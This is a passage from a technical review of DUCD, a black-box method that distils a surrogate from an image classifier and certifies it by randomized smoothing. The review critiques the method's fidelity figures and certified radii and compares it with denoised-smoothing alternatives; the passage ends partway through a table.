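The problem is clearest on MNIST. The surrogate classified every test image correctly, so it disagreed with the target on all 0.35% of images that the target got wrong, yet its ratio exceeds 100%. A perfect score is itself surprising for a model whose training loss contained only the target's outputs. On SVHN, the surrogate also outperformed its ResNet-18 target, with 91.99% accuracy against 91.60%.

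Li and colleagues report no agreement figures, although they could have computed them from the same test predictions. Jagielski and colleagues report both accuracy and agreement for their MixMatch surrogates. Dividing their accuracies by those of the targets (97.36% on SVHN and 95.75% on CIFAR-10) gives the ratios in this table:

| Dataset | Queries | Surrogate accuracy | Accuracy ratio | Agreement |
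|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 250 | 95.82 | 98.42 | 96.38 |
| SVHN | 4,000 | 97.07 | 99.70 | 97.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 87.98 | 91.89 | 88.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 93.29 | 97.43 | 93.99 |

Agreement is 2 to 3.5 points below the ratio in every row. In the second row, the two accuracies differ by 0.29 points, but the labels differ on 2.39% of the images, about eight times as much.

In *On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models*, Pape, Däubener and colleagues (2023) copied CIFAR-10 target classifiers of three sizes. They queried each target with the half of the training data it had not been trained on, and used only the hard labels it returned. The targets' accuracies were 83.6%, 88.2% and 93.7%, and a single pre-trained ResNet agreed with them on 85.18%, 88.91% and 93.72% of test images. A perfect classifier that had never queried a target would have agreed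 with it about as often as the target was right, so high agreement with an accurate target is weak evidence of copying. Combining six different pre-trained networks raised agreement only slightly, to 86.96%, 90.49% and 94.09%.

In Pape and colleagues' largest test, the target was about as accurate as DUCD's, and the surrogate disagreed with the target on 6.28% of images. A similar disagreement rate would be consistent with DUCD's published accuracies, but they establish only that its rate is between 0.14% and 13.84%.

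### Three goals for a copy

Jagielski and colleagues define three goals for someone who copies a model, from the easiest to the hardest:

- *Task accuracy*: the copy should give the true label as often as possible on the task's own distribution of inputs.
- *Fidelity*: the copy should give the target's label as often as possible on a chosen distribution D. In symbols, the aim is to maximise P[A(x) = T(x)] for x drawn from D.
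- *Functional equivalence*: the copy should give the target's output for every possible input.

The accuracy ratio measures progress towards task accuracy. DUCD's stated objective is minimal label disagreement, which is fidelity on the distribution of its query images. Functionally equivalent networks can still have different weights. In a standard ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a neuron by a positive constant and dividing the weights out of it by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. Attacks that recover a network's weights therefore recover them only up to such changes.

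Functional equivalence can be impractical to achieve with queries alone. Jagielski and colleagues construct a two-layer network with 3k hidden neurons, for a chosen k, that outputs zero on all but a fraction p⁻ᵏ of its inputs, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. Finding a nonzero output takes on the order of pᵏ queries. With 8-bit pixels and k = 10, that is about 10²⁴ queries for a network with 30 hidden neurons. They also show that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even given both sets of weights.

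A fidelity figure means little without its distribution. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, in a setting that strongly favours the copier, who had the exact training data and training procedure. They repeated the copying ten times and measured agreement on test images, on adversarial examples computed against the target, and on images of uniformly random pixels:

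| Randomness in training | Test images | Adversarial examples | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same starting weights and data order as the target | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Different starting weights and data order | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

Small variations in GPU arithmetic produced different models even when the starting weights and data order matched. Agreement was more than 20 points lower on the adversarial examples than on the test images. The changes in these examples were fairly large, about 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, but the examples are still far closer to real images than random pixels are, and a certificate concerns inputs near real images.

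*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the maximum fidelity in this experiment. The MixMatch surrogates in the same paper reached 97.61% on SVHN, so 93.4% is not a general upper limit for learned copies.

### How closely students match their teachers

Someone who distils their own model can give the student every advantage, so their results are a useful guide to what a surrogate might achieve with only query access. Stanton and colleagues trained students only on the teacher's outputs and measured how often the two models' top labels agreed on test data. They often gave the student the teacher's architecture, which guarantees that some setting of the student's weights matches the teacher exactly.

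| Teacher and student | Data | Test agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, a small network, to LeNet-5 | MNIST digits plus up to 698,000 similar characters | over 99% |
| ResNet-56 to ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 plus generated images | below 80% |
| Five ResNet-56 networks to one | CIFAR-100 with blended pairs of images | 86% |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 85.5% |
| Five ResNet-50 networks to one | ImageNet | 88.4% |
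| LSTM, a recurrent network, to LSTM | Sentiment of film reviews | 86.5% |

Averaging several networks into one teacher made the teacher easier for the student to match, perhaps because the average is smoother. Doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only two or three points.

Agreement may be poor because the training inputs are too few or too narrow to pin down the teacher's behaviour elsewhere, or because the optimiser fails to match the teacher even on those inputs. Stanton and colleagues found that the optimiser was mainly responsible. When they combined rotations, flips and colour changes, a ResNet-56 student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 60% of the altered images it was training on. A smaller ResNet-20 student reached 78.95% agreement on its training images after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. Starting it from a mixture of 37.5% of the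 teacher's final weights and 62.5% random ones brought agreement to nearly 100%, but starting with 25% or less of the teacher's weights did not. This method requires the teacher's weights, which a trainer with only query access does not have.

More varied queries made the training data harder to fit but often improved agreement on test images. The trainer can check whether poor fit or too little variety is the bigger problem, without new queries, by measuring how often the surrogate agrees with the black box's stored answers. If the surrogate does not match those answers, more queries of the same kind are unlikely to fix the mismatch.

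These figures probably understate the agreement that DUCD's loss can achieve on CIFAR-10. Stanton and colleagues trained with KL divergence, but direct logit matching brought students closer to their teachers in the comparisons of losses above. CIFAR-100 also has ten times as many classes to confuse.

Part of the agreement that Stanton and colleagues measured did not come from copying. As a control, they distilled a second student from a different, independently trained teacher. This student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as the first teacher's own student did. Jagielski and colleagues included a similar control in their attack on a classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. A network that learned from the ImageNet labels, without querying the target, had a fidelity of 95.11% on a looser measure that uses each model's top five classes. Learning from the target's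 answers to 1.3 million queries raised this to 96.24%. Anyone who quotes a surrogate's agreement figure should compare it with that of an equally accurate model that never saw the target.

In later tests, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that students with the same architecture as their teacher never reached 100% agreement with it, although those that agreed more tended to gain more accuracy from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation brought students' answers closer to the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did, but this closeness correlated only weakly with the students' performance.

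Distillation does transfer something specific to the teacher, however. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studied classifiers of jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Distillation lowered the KL divergence from teacher to student for all 30 pairs, by more than half on average. Students of two different architectures made almost the same predictions because they followed the same teacher. How closely they followed it depended on the teacher's confidence. On some jets, distillation led students to make mistakes they would have avoided without a teacher.

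Researchers who study distillation usually treat such inherited mistakes as a problem. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse a simple mathematical model in which the student matches the teacher well but fails at the true task, because the teacher cannot represent part of that task. They warn against judging distillation by imitation alone. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a retained score should not be the default evidence of success, since a student can keep the score and lose other properties. The accuracy ratio is such a score, and a surrogate most needs to keep the target's behaviour around each input.

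### Agreement on data, under noise and throughout a ball

Three measures of agreement matter for certificates, and each takes more evidence to establish than the one before.

*Average agreement on data* is the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which the two models give the same label. Estimating it takes few queries. With 1,000 fresh test images and a true agreement of 95%, the estimate will usually be within about 1.4 points. But it doesn't show whether the models agree on any particular image, and it doesn't cover altered images unless the distribution includes them.

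*Agreement under noise at one input* concerns a single image x and noise ε of a stated size. The noise disagreement is

ζ(x) = P[T(x + ε) ≠ A(x + ε)],

and certificates for the smoothed target depend on it. The trainer can estimate it by sending noisy copies of x to the target. If the models agree on all of 1,000 copies, ζ(x) is below 0.7% with 99.9% confidence. Each image needs its own sample, because an average can hide large differences between images. An average noise disagreement of 1% could mean 1% everywhere, or total disagreement on one image in a hundred and none on the rest.

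*Agreement everywhere in a ball* means that T(z) = A(z) for every z within distance r of x. If the two agree in this way, any certificate of radius r for the surrogate's label at x also holds for the target's. Sampling cannot establish agreement everywhere in the ball.

Two models can agree at every point in a ball of radius 0.5 around an image and still disagree on most noisy copies of that image. In 3,072 dimensions, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 moves an image by about 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 13.9, and the distance hardly varies between samples. The ball therefore contains practically none of the noisy copies.

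### Noisy copies and derivatives

A trainer who wants the surrogate to behave like the target near x as well as at x can include noisy copies of x among the queries. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2018) showed that, for small noise, training on these copies also matches the two models' derivatives.

Let dᵢ(x) = Tᵢ(x) − Aᵢ(x) be the difference between the models' logits for class i, and let ξ be noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. For small ξ, dᵢ is nearly linear:

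dᵢ(x + ξ) ≈ dᵢ(x) + ξ · ∇dᵢ(x).

Squaring the right-hand side gives three terms. The square of dᵢ(x) does not depend on the noise. The cross term 2dᵢ(x) ξ · ∇dᵢ(x) averages to zero because the noise does. The square of ξ · ∇dᵢ(x) averages to σ²‖∇dᵢ(x)‖², since the coordinates of the noise are independent. Summing over the classes gives the expected squared error on noisy copies:

E[Σᵢ dᵢ(x + ξ)²] ≈ Σᵢ dᵢ(x)² + σ² Σᵢ ‖∇Tᵢ(x) − ∇Aᵢ(x)‖².

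The first sum is the ordinary loss at x and the second is the squared difference between the gradients. For example, suppose the input is a single number and the two models have the same logit at x, but the target's logit has slope 5 there and the surrogate's has slope 1. The loss at x is zero, so a trainer who queries only x can't detect the difference in slope. With σ = 0.1, the expected loss on noisy copies is 0.01 × (5 − 1)² = 0.16, so training on them will push the surrogate's slope towards the target's.

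DUCD's absolute-difference loss also penalizes gradient error. If the logits already match at x, the average of |ξ · ∇dᵢ(x)| over Gaussian noise is about 0.8σ‖∇dᵢ(x)‖, so the penalty is proportional to the gradient error, not its square. Hard labels carry much less information about gradients. Small noise doesn't change the label of a confidently classified image, so the labels give no information about the gradients there.

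Srinivas and Fleuret say the remaining error is of order σ⁴, but a second-order expansion contains another term of order σ², equal to dᵢ(x) times the sum of dᵢ's second derivatives. This term vanishes if the logits already match at x, or if both networks are linear around x, as ReLU networks are within a small enough region. The noise used in smoothing moves a CIFAR-10 image far outside any such region. Training on noisy copies with σ = 0.25 is a sensible way to reduce disagreement under noise of that size, but matching the derivatives at x takes much smaller noise.

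Srinivas and Fleuret also tested derivative matching on CIFAR-100, with direct access to the teacher's gradients. To save computation, they matched the gradient of only one output per image. These are the student's test accuracies in per cent:

| Images per class | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching outputs | 28.56 | 33.60 | 45.73 | 50.15 | 56.59 |
| Matching outputs and derivatives | 33.31 | 38.16 | 47.79 | 50.06 | 51.33 |

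Matching derivatives raised the student's accuracy by nearly five points when images were scarce, but lowered it by more than five points with the full dataset. The student had four layers and its teacher nine, so it may have lacked the capacity to match both the teacher's outputs and its derivatives. The experiment didn't measure agreement with the teacher, so we don't know whether matching derivatives made the student a more faithful copy. Matching gradients is also desirable in a surrogate because of how adversarial examples transfer. *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability* (2020) proves a direct connection between the distance between two models' gradients and how well adversarial examples for one work on the other.

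Stanton and colleagues found that adding noise images lowered agreement below that of ordinary training. Those images consisted entirely of random pixels, so they gave the student no information about the teacher's behaviour near real data. The result therefore does not count against querying noisy copies of real pictures.

### The cost of measuring gradients directly

A trainer could also estimate the target's gradients by finite differences. The trainer sends x to the target, then sends a copy with one pixel value increased by a small step s, and divides the change in each logit by s to estimate that logit's derivative with respect to that value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the full set of gradients takes 3,073 queries, including the one for x itself. Doing this for all 50,000 training images would take about 154 million queries, nearly eight times DUCD's budget.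 A single ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels would need 150,529 queries.

Rounding makes the estimates less accurate. If the interface reports probabilities to four decimals, each value can be off by up to 0.00005, and the difference between two values by up to 0.0001. With a step of 0.001, the estimated derivative of that probability can therefore be off by up to 0.1 from rounding alone. A larger step reduces this error but increases the error from curvature.

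Measuring the slope in one random direction takes far fewer queries, only one extra per image. Truong and colleagues do this with a step of 0.001 to train their generator. Querying a copy of the image with a little noise added provides the same sort of information. If DUCD's 20 million queries were spread evenly over 50,000 images, each image would get one clean query and 399 noisy ones. The surrogate's gradients at that image could match the target's in all 399 directions and still be wrong in the other 2,673 dimensions, unless what the surrogate learns from other images happens to correct them.

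## Certifying the surrogate and using it in the target's place

If a defender serves the surrogate's answers in place of the target's, a certificate for the surrogate is enough. DUCD is designed for this use. After distillation, Li and colleagues smooth the surrogate and compute its certified radii in the ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ norms, using a method from *UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022).

### How DUCD computes a radius

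When the noise is Gaussian, Cohen and colleagues' formula gives the ℓ₂ radius directly. Many other noise distributions have no known formula, so Hong and colleagues search for the radius numerically. They start from bounds, estimated by sampling, on p and q, the probabilities of the top label and the runner-up on noisy copies of the input.

Suppose the noise has density μ and an attacker shifts the image by δ. The ratio μ(z − δ)/μ(z) measures how the shift changes the likelihood of noise value z. In the worst case, the base classifier returns the top label where this ratio is lowest and the runner-up where it is highest. Let K be the top label's probability minus the runner-up's after the shift, in this worst case. If K is positive, the smoothed classifier keeps its label under δ. The shifts with K = 0 form the robustness boundary, and the certified radius is the size of the smallest such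 shift in the certificate's norm.

DUCD looks for this smallest shift with two nested searches. The inner one uses binary search to find the length at which K reaches zero in a fixed direction. The outer one uses particle swarm optimisation to look for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. It moves a group of candidate shifts, pulling each towards its own best position so far and the group's best.

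With Gaussian noise of σ = 1, p = 0.977 and q = 0.023, a shift of length 1 gives K = 0.68 and a shift of length 3 gives K = −0.68. The binary search then tries length 2, where K is zero. This holds in every direction, so the ℓ₂ radius is 2, but the ℓ∞ norm of a boundary shift depends on its direction. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing a single value by 2 reaches the boundary, and so does changing all 3,072 values by 0.036 each. The ℓ∞ radius is the smallest ℓ∞ norm of any boundary shift, which is 0.036.

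A search that found only the single-value shift would report an ℓ∞ radius 55 times too large. Any shift the search finds on the boundary is at least as large as the smallest one, so an imperfect search overstates the radius. The bounding tools for deterministic certificates err on the safe side by understating it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest shift is hard to find in high dimensions, and their confidence analysis assumes that the search succeeds. To support this assumption, they show that their radii are close to those given by known formulas for several kinds of noise. They also attacked images within the computed radii, and no attack succeeded. This is good evidence for symmetric noise, where they can start the swarm in promising directions, but the radius is an estimate, not a proven bound.

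Sampling adds another error. The stated confidence of nearly 1 allows an error of 0.1 in the estimated distribution functions behind K, and the algorithm does not subtract that margin. For comparison, an error of 0.1 in p would cut the radius in the Gaussian example from 2 to 1.16.

### Choosing the shape of the noise

DUCD also optimises the noise distribution. Li and colleagues use densities proportional to exp(−|z/α|^β), where β sets the shape and α the width. Laplace noise has β = 1 and Gaussian noise has β = 2, while larger values give a flatter peak and thinner tails. For each of 16 values of β, they trained a ResNet-18 on SVHN with that noise and computed a robustness score, the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

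The best shape for ℓ₂ had β = 2.75 and scored 1.708, compared with 1.424 for Gaussian noise. The best shape for ℓ₁ had β = 0.75 and scored 1.994, compared with 1.741 for Laplace noise. Hong and colleagues ran a similar search on MNIST and found almost no ℓ₂ gain over Gaussian noise, with a best score of 2.208 against 2.198.

DUCD uses one noise shape for the whole classifier. Hong and colleagues also tried tuning the noise separately for each image. But the proof assumes the noise stays the same when the attacker shifts the image, and tuning might produce different noise for the shifted image.

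Li and colleagues went back to Laplace noise for ℓ₁ and Gaussian noise for ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ in the CIFAR-10 comparison, so the optimised shapes do not explain DUCD's results there.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues compare DUCD with two smoothing methods that have white-box access to the target. One applies DUCD's certification stage to the target, and the other is Cohen and colleagues' method. The black-box baseline, ZO-AE-DS, comes from *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2022). It trains a denoiser in front of the target using only queries. Both black-box methods had 20 million queries. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at several ℓ₂ radii, with the robustness score in the last column.

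| Method | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUCD, distilled on CIFAR-10 | 76.00 | 64.28 | 49.15 | 33.20 | 26.71 | 1.162 |
| DUCD, distilled on CIFAR-S | 74.63 | 63.29 | 49.18 | 33.86 | 27.25 | 1.157 |
| DUCD, distilled on CIFAR-10.1 | 76.54 | 65.24 | 46.92 | 29.54 | 24.77 | 1.082 |
| Target with DUCD's smoothing | 77.52 | 64.94 | 49.39 | 34.10 | 26.07 | 1.159 |
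| Target with Cohen and colleagues' smoothing | 75.41 | 65.20 | 45.40 | 33.52 | 26.17 | 1.144 |
| ZO-AE-DS | 12.92 | 12.65 | 11.68 | 11.09 | 10.55 | 0.315 |

DUCD scores almost the same as the smoothed target. Distilling on CIFAR-10.1 lowers its score by about 7%, mainly at the larger radii. The 0.003 lead over white-box access is too small to be meaningful, because each figure comes from 500 test images, and with that many images a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Li and colleagues claim that DUCD improves on Cohen and colleagues' method by 6.33%, 3.50% and 1.81% in the ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ norms, but the scores in their table give 5.3%, 1.6% and 0.2%.

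The score also uses whichever of four noise levels, from 0.25 to 1.0, does best at each radius. A deployed classifier has to use one level for all its users, so its curve lies at or below the reported one.

These figures compare two smoothed models that Li and colleagues certified separately. Similar shares of certified images do not mean that the same images are certified for both models. At radius 1.00, the shares are 49.15% for the surrogate and 49.39% for the target. They add up to less than 100%, so the two sets might not overlap at all. At radius 0.25, at least 53.5% of the test images must be certified for both models. Even for those images, each certificate comes from sampling its own model, and DUCD does not transfer certificates between them.

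### Radii that are too large

Several of the reported radii cannot be right. The clearest cases are in the ℓ∞ norm, where Li and colleagues report certified accuracies of 76.11% at radius 0.25, 55.26% at 0.75 and 26.42% at 3.00. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a grey image with every value at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every other image. The classifier must therefore give any image certified at radius 0.75 the same label as the grey image, so all images certified at that radius share one label. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common in the test set, so only about 10% of the images could be both correctly classified and certified at 0.75.

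A missing unit would not explain the numbers, even though Hong and colleagues state ℓ∞ radii in steps of 1/255. With Gaussian noise, the certified ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ₂ radius divided by the square root of the number of input values, which is 55.4 for CIFAR-10. An ℓ∞ radius of 3/255 would correspond to an ℓ₂ radius of 0.65. At that radius, DUCD's ℓ₂ results imply a certified accuracy of about 59%, far above 26.42%.

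Hong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 scores for Gaussian noise are 0.5392 in ℓ₂ and 0.0098 in ℓ∞, a ratio of 55, as the theory predicts. DUCD's scores are 1.162 and 1.156. Its ℓ∞ figures match its ℓ₂ figures to within about 1.5 points at every radius, so the radii labeled ℓ∞ are probably ℓ₂ radii. A search that considered only single-value shifts would produce this error, since such shifts have the same size in both norms. So would the formula R = (σ/2)(t_A − t_B), which Li and colleagues give for every norm although it does not depend on the norm. If the radii are mislabeled, the first entry in the ℓ∞ row corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0045, or 1.2/255.

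The ℓ₂ radii have a different problem. Li and colleagues report certified accuracies above 26% at radius 3.00, but with 4,000 noisy copies, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues' procedure certifies a radius of at most 2.92, even when all the copies agree. Li and colleagues do not state α, but it would have to be at least 0.0045 to reach 3.00, and near that value all 4,000 copies would have to agree. Hong and colleagues' ImageNet results, which use 1,000 copies per image, show this kind of ceiling. Certified accuracy with Gaussian noise is 27.0% at radius 2.00 and zero at 2.50, just beyond the ceiling of 2.46.

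Li and colleagues' figures for Cohen and colleagues' method are also far above other published results. At radius 2.50 on CIFAR-10, they report 28.96%, while Hong and colleagues report 1.6% with the same number of noisy copies. The two papers use slightly different networks and noise levels, but that hardly explains an 18-fold gap. The comparison between surrogate and target may still hold if the error affects every row in the same way, but the radii themselves are not safe to rely on.

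### Where the robustness comes from

An accurate copy of an ordinary classifier should inherit its weakness to noise. In *Black-box Smoothing*, the first version of their work on denoised smoothing, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured this weakness for a standard ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. The table compares their certified accuracies with DUCD's, in per cent.

| Classifier | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
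|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, smoothed | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network trained on noisy images, smoothed | 59 | 45 | 31 | 21 | 13 |
| DUCD | 76.00 | 64.28 | 55.88 | 49.15 | 39.95 |

After smoothing, the standard network's accuracy was between 9% and 16% even on unaltered images, which is close to guessing. Nothing suggests that the owner of DUCD's target trained it on noise. If the surrogate also copied this target faithfully under noise, smoothing the surrogate should give figures close to those in the first row.

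Some step other than copying must therefore have added the robustness, probably training on noisy images. Li and colleagues' pseudocode for the certified classifier includes a stage that trains it on labelled images with added noise. They also trained a new network for each noise shape in their search. The white-box comparison supports the same explanation. Smoothing the unmodified target would probably have failed, as it did for the standard network, so the "target" in that comparison is likely a retrained network too.

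The labels used in noise training determine what the surrogate learns. If the trainer labels each noisy copy with the target's answer for that copy, the surrogate learns to imitate the target under noise, including its mistakes. The trainer could instead give each noisy copy the label of the clean image, either the true label or the target's answer for that image. The surrogate then learns to ignore the noise and becomes robust by departing from the target. Li and colleagues do not say where the labels in their training stage come from, but only the second approach fits their results.

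The better the noise training works, the less we can infer from the surrogate's certificate about how an ordinary target behaves under noise. If the unmodified target, once smoothed, is right on about 10% of images and the smoothed surrogate is right on at least 76%, the two must give different labels on at least 66% of images.

It also means that the accuracy ratios from the distillation stage do not describe the classifier that users would receive. In Salman and colleagues' table, smoothed networks trained on noise have clean accuracies of 77%, 65% and 45% when chosen for successively larger radii, so users would give up many correct answers on ordinary images to get a guarantee.

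Li and colleagues could test how much each step adds by smoothing the distilled surrogate without further training, and by separately training a ResNet-18 on noisy images without querying the target. The second network would be a realistic alternative for any defender with labelled data. DUCD nearly ties with smoothing a retrained target, which suggests that the target contributes mainly by labelling clean images. This is useful when the defender has no labels.

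### Attacks and input filtering

Li and colleagues also attacked the defended classifiers on CIFAR-10, with two attacks that use the model's gradients (AutoPGD and ACG) and two that use only queries (HSJA and Square Attack). As the allowed ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ change grew, the gradient attacks' success rate rose to 90% on the undefended model but stayed below 20% on DUCD. These results are for the surrogate and don't show how the original target would perform on the same images.

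In the ℓ∞ norm, attacks succeeded almost every time, and DUCD and the smoothed target lowered the success rate by only about 10 points. The rate was below 50% for the version distilled on CIFAR-10.1. Li and colleagues attribute this lower rate to the different training distribution.

They conclude that smoothing has a rigorous guarantee against ℓ∞ attacks in theory but fails in practice because many inputs do not pass certification. That explanation conflicts with their table. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no change to an image can exceed 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. If 26.42% of images had a certified radius of 3.00, no ℓ∞ attack could succeed on them, and the overall success rate could not exceed 74%. Apart from a small probability of sampling error, an attack cannot succeed within a valid certified radius, so the attacks are further evidence that the ℓ∞ radii are wrong.

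In a second use of DUCD, the target stays in service and the smoothed surrogate filters its inputs. The surrogate uses 1,000 noisy copies of each input for certification, and only inputs that pass reach the target. More than 90% of inputs passed, and nearly all did when the noise level was zero. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the filter accepts clean images and makes the target more robust.

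The pass rate supports only the first conclusion, since a filter that accepted everything would score 100%. Evidence that the filter protects the target would have to include how many attacked images pass and how often the target mislabels those. For example, an attacker may turn an image x into an x′ that the smoothed surrogate labels "cat" with a large certified radius but the target labels "dog". The filter would then accept x′, and the user would receive "dog".

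The system could close this gap by returning the target's answer only if it matches the smoothed surrogate's label at x′ and that label has a certified radius greater than r. Otherwise it would refuse to answer. If the attacker moved the image by at most r, the smoothed surrogate would give the original image x the same label, so any answer the system returned would be the surrogate's label for x. The attacker could still cause refusals, and the surrogate's label could still be wrong. Li and colleagues do not describe such a check.

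Replacing the target with the surrogate measurably improved privacy. Li and colleagues tried to infer whether particular images were in the target's training set, a test in which random guessing succeeds half the time. Their attack succeeded about 57% of the time against the target and 52% against the surrogate.

### Keeping the target in the pipeline

Denoised smoothing leaves the target T unchanged. Salman and colleagues add Gaussian noise to copies of the input, pass each copy through a denoiser D and send the result to T. They then count the labels T(D(x + ε)) and apply the usual formula. The certificate covers the smoothed version of T with D in front.

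The denoiser is trained partly to restore the pixels and partly to preserve the target's label. Training it to preserve the label requires gradients through a classifier, which queries do not provide. The CIFAR-10 experiments with query access therefore used 14 ordinary classifiers as stand-ins, none of them distilled from the target. Certified accuracy was 45% at radius 0.25 and 20% at radius 0.50, compared with 56% and 41% when the target's own gradients were used.

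A poor stand-in can produce a poor denoiser, but the certificate remains valid. If the target labels the denoised images less consistently, p falls and the computed radius shrinks. DUCD computes its certificate without the target, so errors in its surrogate do not shrink the radius in this way.

ZO-AE-DS estimates the target's gradients from queries instead of using stand-ins. Zhang and colleagues place an autoencoder between the denoiser and the target. Its encoder compresses each image from 3,072 numbers to 192, and its decoder turns these back into an image for the target. Estimating a gradient by changing one of the 192 numbers at a time takes about 193 queries instead of 3,073. The defender has the weights of the encoder and denoiser, so it can use this estimate to train both by ordinary backpropagation.

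Zhang and colleagues report far better results, for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, than those in the DUCD comparison. Smoothed accuracy on clean images appears under radius 0.

| Method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-AE-DS | 72.23 | 54.87 | 35.50 | 16.37 |
| Same design with the target's true gradients | 75.97 | 59.12 | 38.50 | 18.18 |
| Estimated gradients without an autoencoder | 44.81 | 19.16 | 5.06 | 0.30 |

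The query budget probably accounts for most of the difference from DUCD's figure of 12.92% at radius 0.25. With 50,000 training images, one pass over the data takes about 9.65 million queries, so a budget of 20 million allows two passes. Zhang and colleagues trained for 600 passes, or about 5.8 billion queries. After two passes the system would have learned little. The rerun scored between 10.55% and 12.92% at every radius, which is close to what a classifier that always gives the same label would score. The comparison shows that ZO-AE-DS is unsuitable for a budget of 20 million queries, which is a real advantage for DUCD, but it does not show that ZO-AE-DS certifies poorly when queries are plentiful. *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (2023) keeps the estimated gradients and changes the denoiser's architecture.

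*DE-CROP* (Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty, 2022) combines distillation with a certificate for the target's own answers. When the target is a black box, Nayak and colleagues train a surrogate with a model-stealing method, use its gradients to train a denoiser, and then discard the surrogate. To certify an image, they add noise to copies of it, denoise them, send them to the target, and count the labels it returns.

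DE-CROP is designed for defenders who have very few training images. For each image, it creates an adversarial example just across a decision boundary and another image whose logits lie between those of the original and the adversarial example. The denoiser learns to process noisy versions of these images so that the classifier's outputs resemble those for the clean original. With 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and full access to the classifier, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 9.2% to 27.2% and clean accuracy from 29.8% to 57.6%.

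In the black-box test the target was an AlexNet, and the surrogate was either a ResNet-18 or an AlexNet of half the size. Nayak and colleagues report that performance dropped only marginally with either surrogate, compared with full access to the target. The surrogate evidently did not need the target's architecture to be useful for training a denoiser. Its gradients only had to help improve the denoiser, which is a much weaker requirement than matching the target's label on every noisy copy.

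### Which system the certificate covers

Each of these certificates applies to a particular smoothed classifier, so it covers users only if they receive that classifier's answers, computed with the same noise and denoiser.

| Design | System with the guarantee | Target queries for each new certificate |
|---|---|---|
| DUCD as a replacement | Smoothed surrogate | None |
| DUCD as a filter | Smoothed surrogate, but not the target's answer | One, for the answer itself |
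| Denoised smoothing | Smoothed target with a denoiser | One per noisy copy |
| ZO-AE-DS | Smoothed target with a denoiser and autoencoder | One per noisy copy |
| DE-CROP | Smoothed target with a denoiser | One per noisy copy |

Keeping the target in the pipeline preserves what it learned about the task, but every answer then takes many queries. DUCD's 20 million queries would be enough to certify 5,000 images with 4,000 noisy copies each. A surrogate would save queries for a defender who expects to certify more images than that, provided users accept its answers instead of the target's. If the contract requires the target's answers, DE-CROP is the better use of a distilled model.

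The certificate leaves questions open even for the system it covers. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to model security. They say that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging a certification scheme, and that security risks arise when users read too much into the word "guaranteed". DUCD's ℓ∞ table illustrates the first problem, since a buyer comparing scores would have no reason to suspect the radii. A company would create the second problem if it advertised the surrogate's certificate while still serving the target's answers.

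Cullen and colleagues also name a paradox of "detection without distinction", which fits DUCD's filter well. An input that fails certification may be an attack or an ordinary image near a decision boundary. An attacked image may pass if the attacker has moved it far enough into the wrong class, because the certificate concerns the neighbourhood of the received image and does not identify the original.

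## Carrying a certificate to the smoothed target

If the target stays in service, a client needs a certificate for the target's own answers. The smoothed-target claim depends only on the probability that the target T returns the label c on a noisy copy of an image x. Estimating the same probability for the surrogate A requires no queries to T. A modest number of queries then bounds how far T's probability can fall below A's.

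### The transfer condition

Suppose A returns c on a share p of the noisy copies of x, and the noise disagreement ζ (the probability that A and T label a noisy copy differently) is known. T can return something other than c on a noisy copy only if A also does so or the two models disagree on that copy. The first event has probability 1 − p and the second has probability ζ, so

P[T(x + ε) ≠ c] ≤ (1 − p) + ζ, and therefore P[T(x + ε) = c] ≥ p − ζ.

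The smoothing theorem now applies to T with p − ζ in place of p. If p − ζ exceeds 1/2, the smoothed target returns c everywhere within the radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p − ζ).

Ugare and colleagues proved this as Theorem 2 of *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*. In their work, the two networks are an original and an approximation made by storing the weights at lower precision (quantization) or deleting the smallest weights (pruning). The theorem extends to a distilled surrogate because the proof compares only labels and so holds for any two classifiers. However, a distilled surrogate may have a much larger ζ than a quantized copy.

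For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the radius falls as follows:

| Noise disagreement ζ | Lower bound on the target's share of c | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
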